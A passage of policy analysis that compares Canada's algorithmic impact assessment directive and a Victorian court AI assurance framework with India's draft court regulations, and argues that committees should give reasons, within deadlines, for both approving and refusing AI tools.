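The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already requires federal departments to justify automation publicly, by completing and releasing an algorithmic impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The directive doesn't apply to courts. It covers systems that support administrative decisions as well as those that make them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment by having an official make the final decision.

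The assessment is a questionnaire that scores a system and places it in one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that taking measures to reduce the risks does not lower the assigned level. Departments must update the published assessment on a schedule and whenever they change what the system does or where they use it. India's draft lacks the specific provisions on updates that SFLC.in wanted.

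A questionnaire about risk can leave out why a department wants the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed "Reasons for Automation" among the issues to address. Published assessments now include the department's answers on whether it considered non-automated alternatives and what would happen without the system. Departments fill in the forms themselves, so much of the value comes from publication, which lets outsiders dispute the answers.

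The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation* recommends an assurance framework for courts, based on one the state government is piloting. Before developing or buying a tool, a court would ask, among other things, whether the estimated savings leave out indirect costs and whether court users might get worse results than they do now. If a medium or high risk remained, the court would have to carry out a more detailed assessment and consult the people likely to be affected. Regulation 35 of India's draft does not require either question or any consultation.

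Both models require a tool's supporters to justify it, but neither requires anyone to justify a refusal. A Canadian department could reject a good system without completing the questionnaire. India's courts could have reasons for both approvals and refusals if their committees kept explaining refusals and also published a short statement of reasons with the assessment for each approved tool.

### Would reasons both ways cancel the presumption?

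The presumption in favour of adoption can coexist with a duty to give reasons for adopting. In the invented example, the committee gives its reasons for approving the translation software and still relies on Regulation 16. If it had no duty to give reasons, it could have approved the same software without admitting that the evidence was inconclusive.

The presumption would disappear if the committee had to prove that a tool's benefits outweighed its risks, because it would have to refuse the tool whenever the evidence was doubtful. Drafters who want to keep the presumption should therefore require adoption to be reasonable, the standard Regulation 16(2) already sets for restrictions.

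Even so, a duty to explain approvals would weaken the pressure to adopt. Under the draft, a busy committee could approve a listed use in one line but might need two pages to refuse it. Some supporters may want to keep that difference to offset officials' tendency to refuse. But a committee that approves a tool to avoid writing two pages has not assessed the tool, and the time saved does not benefit the people who bear the risk.

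A better objection is that, without a deadline, a committee that had to write two pages for either answer could avoid the work by leaving ordinary applications undecided. A time limit would largely solve this. The rules could require the committee to approve, refuse or order a test by its second meeting after receiving an application, and to give reasons for its choice. For routine tools, such as software that fills in names on standard notices, the committee could write one statement for the whole class.
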